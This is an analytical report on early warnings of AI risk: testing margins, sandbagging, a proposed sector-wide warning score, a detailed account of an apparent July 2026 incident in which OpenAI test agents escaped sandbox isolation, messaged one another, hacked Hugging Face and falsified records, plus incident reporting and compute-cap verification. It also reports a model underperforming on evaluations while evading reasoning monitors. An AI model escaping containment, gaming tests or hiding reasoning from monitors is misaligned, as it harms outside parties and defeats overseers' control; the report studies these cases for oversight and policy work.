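Suppose a company expects a dangerous ability in 12 months and needs 8 months to prepare. If progress is more than 1.5 times as fast as the company expected, the ability will arrive before it is ready.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined its margin by progress instead of time. Its tests were supposed to raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of six in "effective compute" short of a threshold. Effective compute counts both extra computing power and more efficient methods. As an illustration of normal progress, Anthropic's current policy uses growth of 9 times a year, with a factor of three from each source. Doubling the rate of progress puts two years' growth into one, which makes it 9 × 9 = 81 times a year. The time a sixfold margin lasts, in months, is

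12 × ln(6) / ln(growth per year).

In the worst case, a model enters the margin just after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. The last two columns subtract that delay:

| Growth per year | The margin lasts | Warning left if tests are 3 months apart | Warning left if tests are 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 27 times (1.5 times as fast) | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
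| 81 times (twice as fast) | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | None |

Doubling the speed halves the margin but cuts the warning by a much larger proportion, because the gap between tests stays the same. With tests three months apart, the warning falls by almost three quarters, to 1.9 months. OpenAI's 27-day response to Astra would still be fast enough, but a four-month response would not.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It also required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. That rule protects better against a sudden acceleration, because it depends on progress rather than elapsed time. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, it would grow fourfold in 3.8 months, leaving 1.1 months before it exceeded a sixfold margin.

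All these figures depend on testers being able to tell when a model is within a factor of six of a threshold, which they could not do reliably. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, because its methods could not give confident predictions, and it dropped the sixfold requirement. Its reason was sound, but a company that doesn't know how far a model is from danger needs to start its safeguards earlier.

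### Models that recognise tests

A low score is reassuring only if the model did not deliberately underperform, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Mehta cites experiments from 2024 in which models could deliberately do worse on tests they recognised. In April 2025 OpenAI's framework listed sandbagging as a subject for research. The company said it would either find tests that overcame the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that its models will stay safe in high-stakes settings, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

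The evidence on Astra is more worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. It could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was less likely to write anything incriminating. Astra did this mostly when instructed to, so the result is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But it shows that the usual check, reading the model's reasoning, might miss sandbagging. It is also hard to choose a cautious upper limit without knowing how much ability a model is holding back.

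This makes some of Astra's good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have behaved better, or it may have left less evidence for the monitors to find. Reported workplace injuries can similarly fall because work has become safer or because workers report fewer of them.

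Another test depended less on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. Testers can observe an attempt directly, so Astra could not have hidden one just by leaving it out of its reasoning, although it could have recognised the trap and held back.

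A rough calculation shows how much this possibility matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would attack such targets in real use. A test catches 90% of models that would, and wrongly flags 5% of those that would not. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 3%:

0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.026.

Now suppose that half the dangerous models the test would have caught recognise it and behave well. The test then catches only 45%, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 13%:

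0.20 × 0.55 / (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.126.

A failed test loses less of its value as evidence. It would raise the chance of danger to 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. These numbers are invented, but a model's ability to recognize tests generally weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. High scores on capability tests remain especially reliable because a model can't fake a working browser break-in, although it can pretend to be incapable of one.

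Developers can partly avoid the problem by measuring real work. To judge whether its models are close to automating AI research, Google DeepMind may look at how much they have sped up its research. A model is less likely to treat months of ordinary work as a test, but this evidence arrives only after the company has come to rely on the model. OpenAI also concludes from Astra that it needs ways to check a model's alignment without relying on reading its reasoning.

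### Mehta's proposal for a sector-wide warning

Companies run most of these tests on one model at a time, so no company can easily see that risks are rising across the industry. Mehta proposes a warning system modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It would cover the AI systems that developers use internally, which face less regulation than the ones they sell and are often more capable. A government body would collect reports from developers and calculate three scores for each model.

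Compute at risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is the effective computing power used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. Both *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level seen in the industry so far.

The second score counts the hours experts have spent red-teaming the model, weighted by each tester's independence from the developer and access to the model. The third, a robustness score from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack, in unfamiliar situations and on long tasks. Developers with risky or poorly tested models would have to do more testing and accept tighter limits on how they use those models.

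Mehta works through an imaginary research agent that took 3 × 10^26 computing operations to train. About 400 researchers use it, and it can write to a system that feeds the company's products. Its estimated autonomy is 0.70 and its reach 0.15, so its compute at risk is

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

That is below the top risk tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the plausible ranges are wide, and Mehta uses the upper end of each, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the agent in the top tier. Disclosing more can lower the score, but here the developer would have to reveal more than the agent's tools to leave the top tier. If autonomy were known to be exactly 0.70 but reach could still be as high as 0.25, the score would be 5.25 × 10^25, still just inside the top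 tier.

The red-team hours are as follows:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

This model has fewer than the 1,000 weighted hours required of a top-tier model, and its robustness score of 0.62 is below the required 0.75. The developer would have to cut the agent off from the product system until an independent audit, restrict its network access, stop giving it new users or tools, and pay for more outside testing.

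The weights and limits are placeholders, and the outcome depends on them. If the developer's own team had an independence weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours, and the model would pass this part without further testing. Even with the original weights, the developer could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff. Ten people could do that within a month. A safety institute with full access would need 412 hours and would probably find more weaknesses. Mehta wants to discount repeated tests of the same weaknesses, which would make adding staff hours less attractive.

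Mehta expects developers to optimise the scores without reducing the risk, and considers this the system's most important structural weakness. To counter it, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's own score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. These measures would help most with compute at risk, where the developer might otherwise choose its own assumptions. A developer could still train a model to do well on the robustness tests without making it safer elsewhere, especially if the model can distinguish the tests from ordinary use.

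Mehta's scheme counts an hour with full access to a model's internals five times as much as an hour spent only sending it ordinary requests. This weighting would reward a change OpenAI has begun to make. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and safeguards and have a secure place to work on site.

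Compute at risk can miss the kind of industry-wide build-up that the warning system is supposed to reveal. It measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leading system, so the scores would not rise if every developer doubled its models' autonomy at the same time. Mehta's index of sudden industry-wide progress also uses benchmark trends and the crossing of dangerous-capability thresholds, which would detect some of what the main score misses.

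The system has not yet been tried, and neither of the American agencies that Mehta suggests could run it has the power to demand reports. Mehta also concedes that precise-looking scores could give false assurance. The simplest part of the proposal, and perhaps the most useful, is for the government body to check whether the same method of defeating safeguards works at two or more companies, or whether several companies cross a dangerous threshold at about the same time. Companies could start sharing the reports needed for this without agreeing on any weights.

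## AI incident reports: what a failure shows and how fast regimes respond

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had not told them to, and it took nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible. Investigators, journalists and state lawyers have since reconstructed much of what happened, which makes it possible to date the early signs, identify who could see them and measure how quickly officials responded.

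### The break-in

The agents were taking a very hard test of hacking ability. As in other capability tests, OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its released models. The company meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions through a shared internal software service, where they left one another messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

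METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, while OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up the answers. Many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the break-in, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand. An agent with an impossible task had made the first known escape attempt, in May, but the company seems to have seen the connection only afterwards.

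The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or applications, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It was a failure in use, and also a precursor event because the same weaknesses could lead to something much worse.

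### Signs before the attack

The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August gives dates for several earlier signs. The last column shows the number of days from each sign to 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face's servers began.

| Date | Sign | Who knew at the time | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file | Apparently nobody | 60 |
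| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and use the message board | An internal team that saw examples of both | 46 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they let the test continue | On-call security staff | 14 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of the shared service | Incident responders | 6 |

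The sighting in late May gave OpenAI 46 days of lead time, much longer than it took to stop the test. When another alert came on 19 July, the company began shutting the test down the same day.

Responders had traced the alert of 27 June to the message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know the board existed. Staff blocked the flaw that the agents had used, revoked the agents' access and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another route to the internet and built a new message board. The repairs had fixed some faulty software but had not stopped the agents from looking for ways out.

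OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. No court has ruled on these allegations. A company spokesperson, quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have indeed said that their models hacked real systems during tests.

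The decision of 27 June is easier to excuse than that of 7 July, because the problem was harder to see at the time. In June the staff had an alert and what looked like a harmless explanation for it. By 7 July they had found an administrator-level break-in on an internal service, and a wider check before restarting would probably have delayed testing by only a few days.

OpenAI also had evidence that nobody had examined. When it later reviewed the training runs behind the research model, it found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on. It then ran its product monitoring system, which it had not used during the tests, on records of the attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A rising rate of cheating would have been a useful leading indicator, although reviewers who did not yet know what to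 look for would have found less of it than OpenAI did afterwards.

No outsider could see any of these signs. Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Until their findings, the public had believed that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

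OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the incidents in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigation also did not cover the company's own handling of the affair. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not explain why staff let the tests continue. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account and California's allegations about that. After the Texas City explosion, by contrast, federal investigators could question hundreds of people about managers' decisions.

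OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

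A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for these restrictive terms. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that American crash investigators have, and companies to be legally required to submit to an investigation after a severe incident. The objection is sound about scope, because a company that invites investigators can keep its own decisions out of the inquiry. But voluntary access produced a detailed report 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and no government inquiry has published anything comparable.

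Even unlimited access would have left some doubt about the evidence. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records.

### How quickly governments responded

American states moved first. A coalition of 15 demanded explanations on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. The first public report of the European Commission's questions, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), appeared on 14 October. The Commission's AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's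 summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| 3 August | 15 states demand explanations | 13 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 34 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 36 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
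| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | 71 |
| 14 October | Euronews reports the Commission's questions | 85 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations | 136 |

OpenAI released Astra, a more capable model, before California served its subpoena and about six weeks before anyone reported the Commission's questions. By the time California sued, Astra had been on the market for 74 days. OpenAI had delayed Astra and strengthened its safeguards before releasing it. But the lawyers were examining a testing system that the company had since rebuilt and models it had since locked away. Their work came too late to affect Astra's release, though it may still produce rules for the next system or make other companies more careful.

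In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) suggests ways to measure such delays. The paper is about robots and employment and contains no measurements of its own, but two of its ideas apply here. Reporting latency is the time before an event becomes reliably visible to the authorities. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or provides money or other material support, but does not count public statements or preliminary consultations.

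The reporting latency for the attack was 10 days, from 11 to 21 July. The latency for the late May sighting was about three months, because OpenAI first described it in the August report.

The institutional lag depends on which response one counts. If Alabama's subpoena counts as opening a formal review, the lag was 34 days. The Commission had still not opened one after 138 days. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and might begin formal proceedings that month or in January. No government had yet changed what OpenAI was obliged to do. California has sued for binding orders, so the lag before OpenAI's obligations change will last at least until a judge grants some. A changed obligation is the most relevant end point for preventing a second break-in, and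 the slowest to arrive.

Part of the European delay comes from unclear law. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, three weeks after the attack, and the AI Act exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for a violation.

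### What companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The public does not receive the report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, so the company did not have to report the break-in under SB 53.

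In the EU, reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office. The code of practice that OpenAI signed sets the deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Both duties mainly concern harm or breaches that have already happened, so most near misses fall outside them. It is also unclear whether they cover incidents like the one in which OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this is neither clearly a security breach nor clearly serious harm. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says Reuters found that OpenAI had known about the posts for weeks without disclosing them.

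According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said its staff treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it within a day, but saw the wiki posts as another example of misaligned behaviour that the company had already described in its research. Because OpenAI chose to classify the posts this way, the public learned of them only through the press. The company has since said it is "past time" to define a standard for reporting such incidents.

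A duty to report near misses might have given useful warning before July. If California's 15-day limit had covered any escape from a test environment, the state would have received a report of the sighting of about 26 May by 10 June, a month before the attack. But a report of the 27 June alert would not have been due until 12 July, the attack's second day.

State officials might not have known what to do with the report in June, when OpenAI's own staff had not seen its importance. They might also have received many other reports. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR recommends that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones more deeply, ideally with independent researchers. That would limit the number of full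 investigations while keeping a record of smaller events. A duty to report that begins when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look very hard, so a regulator would need to require monitoring as well as reports.

### Why incident counts mislead

Two large databases recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The increase could mean that AI did more harm, that people used it more, or that they reported a larger share of incidents.

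Separating the first two explanations requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks that AI systems performed. Suppose agents cause 200 recorded incidents in 100 million tasks one year and 300 incidents in 300 million tasks the next. The count rises by half, but the rate falls from two incidents per million tasks to one. Similarly, if AI use doubled between 2024 and 2025, the rate of recorded incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by less than 55%, the rate rose. The two totals don't include a measure of use, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

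A falling rate is not always reassuring either. In OpenAI's July tests, 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board, or at most about 6%. That small share was enough, because the agents could pool what they found. If companies run ten times as many agents and halve the rate of escapes, the number of escapes will still rise fivefold.

Reporting affects the count in another way:

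recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone notices × share of those that someone reports.

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year, and companies notice half of them and report 40% of those they notice. The database receives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200 reports. The next year, a new law requires monitoring and reporting. Companies notice 75% of incidents and report 80% of those, while better safeguards cut the actual number to 700. The database receives 700 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 420 reports. The count more than doubles even though incidents fell by 30%, because companies noticed and reported a larger share of them. The rise in reported near misses at American mines after a death probably had a similar cause.

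Public incident counts can fall well short of the actual number. California alleges, as Xinhua reported, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 of them public. If that is right, the public knew of about a third at most, and publishing the rest would roughly triple the count without any agent behaving worse. OpenAI has also disclosed six further cases of worrying behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Each such disclosure makes the company's record look worse than if it had said nothing.

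Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The editors of the AI Incident Database filed the whole attack on Hugging Face as one incident, number 1604, with 12 reports attached, so it counts the same in a yearly total as one deepfake. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to sort news stories, separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where harm is plausible. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classes a company's warning about its future models as a hazard. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records a staff reorganisation, on the grounds that losing the team makes future incidents more likely. That may well be true, but a total that includes such entries partly measures how much journalists write about AI companies.

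Comparing companies by their incident counts is riskier still. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from before the break-in, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehaved seven times as often. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed. A regulator who penalised companies for the number of incidents they disclosed would give them a reason to disclose less.

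## An international agreement on AI training: which early signs could be checked

Incident counts depend on what companies notice and choose to report. Computing power is harder to conceal, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill whole buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Some researchers therefore want governments to cap the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model. No international agreement sets such a cap, but two studies examine how governments could check whether others were complying with one.

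*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the most dangerous AI development. They assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade inspectors, and they admit that the size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

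### Chips, data centres and training runs

Chips are the easiest part to check. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. At the data centre, they would count random samples and install cameras so that nobody could move chips between visits. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to find, because Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them.

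Governments would also declare their data centres, and others would look for undeclared ones using satellites, spies and electricity data. This works for large sites but not for small ones. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. A government could split 100,000 chips among 20 such sites and link them for one training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for buildings.

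The hardest task is to find out what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a model or answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long the main methods would take to prepare:

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Preparation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and count chips | How many chips each site has | Under 1 year | Misses chips that nobody registered |
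| Time a chip's replies to distant servers | Roughly where the chip is | 2–4 years | A government could extract the chip's secret key and fake the replies |
| Limit the links between groups of chips | That those chips can't join a large training run | Under 1 year | Better ways to train over slow links |
| Repeat samples of declared work | Whether the declaration is true | 1–5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
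| Attach a tamper-proof monitor to each chip | What the chip is doing | 2–5 years | Both sides must trust the monitor |

Limiting the links between groups of chips works because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer questions can work in small groups and send out little except text. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with the outside. They would need cameras and site visits but wouldn't need to read any code. The limits would hinder some permitted work, such as generating video.

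A data centre's operator would save copies of the model during training, along with the data and code, so that inspectors could check the declared work. The inspectors would choose a few stretches of training, repeat them elsewhere and see whether they got the same result. They would then add up the verified work and ask whether the remaining chip time was enough for a forbidden run. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, which complicates the sum. An operator might declare a run of 10^25 operations when the chips had done 1.5 × 10^25, and a cheat could hide other work in that gap.

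Harack and colleagues focus on protecting secrets during these checks. Equipment in each data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that reveal nothing about the data but can later be used to prove that nobody has altered it. The inspected country would then send the data itself to a neutral data centre that both sides had examined. A program there would test the data against the rules and report only whether it complied.

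Whether a check gives any warning depends on when it happens. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that catching a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Before training, inspectors could review the plan and unlock the chips only if it complied. During training, they could test unfinished versions of the model. They would have the most evidence after training, but by then the country might already have the forbidden model.

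Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be verifiable even if governments needed them very soon, because inspectors with enough access can do without some of the missing technology, in the extreme case by reading the code.

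The two studies differ mainly over how much access governments would allow. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same technology and guard it closely, which seems the safer assumption for the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart concede that most of their methods need years of research, and this deserves some weight because their institute would like such an agreement to be practical. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work adds that companies now sell more chips specialised for running models, but that a determined government might still train on them.

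### How long a forbidden run would take

Suppose the agreement is meant to stop anyone from training a model with 10^27 operations. The time needed is

days = *C* / (*N* × *s* × *u* × 86,400),

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *s* the operations each chip can do per second, and *u* the share of that speed it reaches in practice. There are 86,400 seconds in a day. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it reaches 40% of that, 100,000 chips need

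10^27 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400) = 289 days.

The next table compares this with inspections every 90 days. It assumes the worst case, in which the run starts just after a visit.

| Chips | Length of the run | Visits during the run | Time left after the first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 289 days | 3 | 199 days |
| 200,000 | 145 days | 1 | 55 days |
| 300,000 | 96 days | 1 | 6 days |
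| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 0 | None |

Quarterly inspections would be frequent enough for the smallest of these clusters but too infrequent to be useful for the largest. Unannounced visits at the same average rate would have only a little over a 25% chance of falling during a 29-day training run.

Governments also need time to respond. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, has published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft gives a government accused of a violation five days to explain itself. If its answer doesn't settle the matter, a council votes on a special inspection, and the government must then open the site within 24 hours. The process would take at least six days, not counting the vote, so inspectors investigating a suspected training run on 300,000 chips would arrive just as it ended.

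A million chips would be hard to hide. If each used as much power as an H100, together they would need about 1,200 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Harack and colleagues estimate that there are only a few million cutting-edge AI chips in the world. A secret run would more likely use many small sites and take longer. If splitting 100,000 chips among 20 sites made the work 30% slower, the run would last 376 days. Inspectors would have more than a year to detect it, but they would not find it by visiting declared sites.

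The share of chips that inspectors can monitor matters for the same reason. Harack and colleagues imagine a system that perfectly monitors 80% of a country's chips, and say there is no short answer to how worrying the other 20% should be. It depends partly on how many chips the country has. If it has 100,000, the 20,000 unmonitored chips would need about four years for the forbidden run. If it has a million, the 200,000 unmonitored chips could finish in 145 days.

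Several assumptions could make all these times shorter:

- Chips may get faster. Doubling their speed halves the length of each run, so 100,000 chips would need 145 days.
- Training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, 100,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in 32 days instead of 289.
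- A country may start from a model it trained legally. If the cap were 9 × 10^26, it could openly do 90% of the work and then need only 29 days with 100,000 chips, or three days with a million.

The last problem also applied to Iran's breakout time, which depended on the uranium it already had as well as on its centrifuges. The remedy is to set the cap well below the level that governments fear. If the cap were 10^26, a country that had reached it would still need 260 days with 100,000 chips to get to that level.

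A very low cap creates a different difficulty, because a developer could exceed it before inspections of training runs gave useful warning. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which 100,000 chips could reach in seven hours, so the drafters rely on controlling the chips. Governments would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to monitored sites, and would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the cap, so the groups exempt from monitoring pose little danger as long as nobody links them.

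### Five candidate indicators

An agreement of this kind would produce several measures that governments could follow from the start:

| Indicator | What it shows | Who can observe it | Lead time | How cheaply a government can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | How much of the country's computing power inspectors can account for | Inspectors at factories and data centres | Months or more, if chips go missing before a run starts | Cheaply on paper, but at high cost if inspectors compare the register with factory records and count chips |
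| Data-centre declarations | Where the government says its chips are | Inspectors, and other governments with satellites | Months for a large site under construction, perhaps none for a small one | Cheaply, by leaving out small sites |
| Inspector access | Whether the government lets inspectors see what they ask to see | Inspectors, and the public if they publish refusals | Days to months, depending on how far a run has got | At some cost, by opening harmless sites quickly and delaying the others |
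| Disputes resolved | Whether governments answer each other's concerns | The governments involved and the treaty's staff | Usually short, because a dispute starts with a suspicion | Cheaply, by not raising disputes or by closing them without an answer |
| Undeclared sites found | That at least one declaration was false | Intelligence agencies, inspectors and whistleblowers | Up to the rest of the run, or none if the model is finished | A count of zero is cheap if nobody searches |

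Chip registration is the most promising of the five, if inspectors compare the register with factory output. A country has to obtain chips before it can train anything, so a missing batch gives an earlier signal than a suspicious training run. If 50,000 chips left a factory and inspectors could find only 45,000, the other 5,000 would be worth tracing even if every declared data centre complied with the agreement. The record has to start early and have no gaps, because a gap may be impossible to fill later, as with Iran's centrifuges.

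Under the draft treaty, governments would have to update their registers only every 90 days, but they would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The notice is probably more useful, because an inspector who finds chips moving without it has evidence of a violation without waiting for the next register update.

A count of undeclared sites is the hardest sign to interpret. Any site found proves that a declaration was false, but a count of zero may mean only that nobody looked in the right place, as in Iraq before 1991. The count would be easier to interpret if it were published with details of how hard inspectors had searched and what size of site they could have expected to find.

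A perfect record of access could mean that other governments had never asked for a difficult inspection. Under the draft treaty, a special inspection needs a majority of a 15-member council, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council always sit. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control agreements for *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, written at the research sprint that also produced the verification intensity score. They note that governments have tended not to demand such inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally.

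They propose that unusual readings from power grids, chip sales or cloud services should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would speed up the response and make it harder to protect an ally. It would also produce false alarms, and governments would argue about where to set the threshold. Still, the training times above support their broader recommendation to rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use site visits to follow up on what it detects.

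### What governments promised in 2026

Governments' actual commitments on AI are much looser. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did, however, set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agree to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which they planned the next exchange for November at the latest.

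Outsiders can easily see whether officials meet, but meeting takes little effort and doesn't show that either side has restrained anything. An end to the dialogue would be more informative. American–Russian stability talks ended in 2022, almost four years before New START expired without a successor, and a similar break between Washington and Beijing would make an agreement on training less likely.

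The incident channel could be more useful, but the governments were still developing it on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. It could warn one country of an incident that started in the other, but only after somebody noticed it. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a hotline could not have shortened that delay. Governments may also keep incidents secret. Harack and colleagues recall that the Soviet Union tried to conceal the Chernobyl meltdown.

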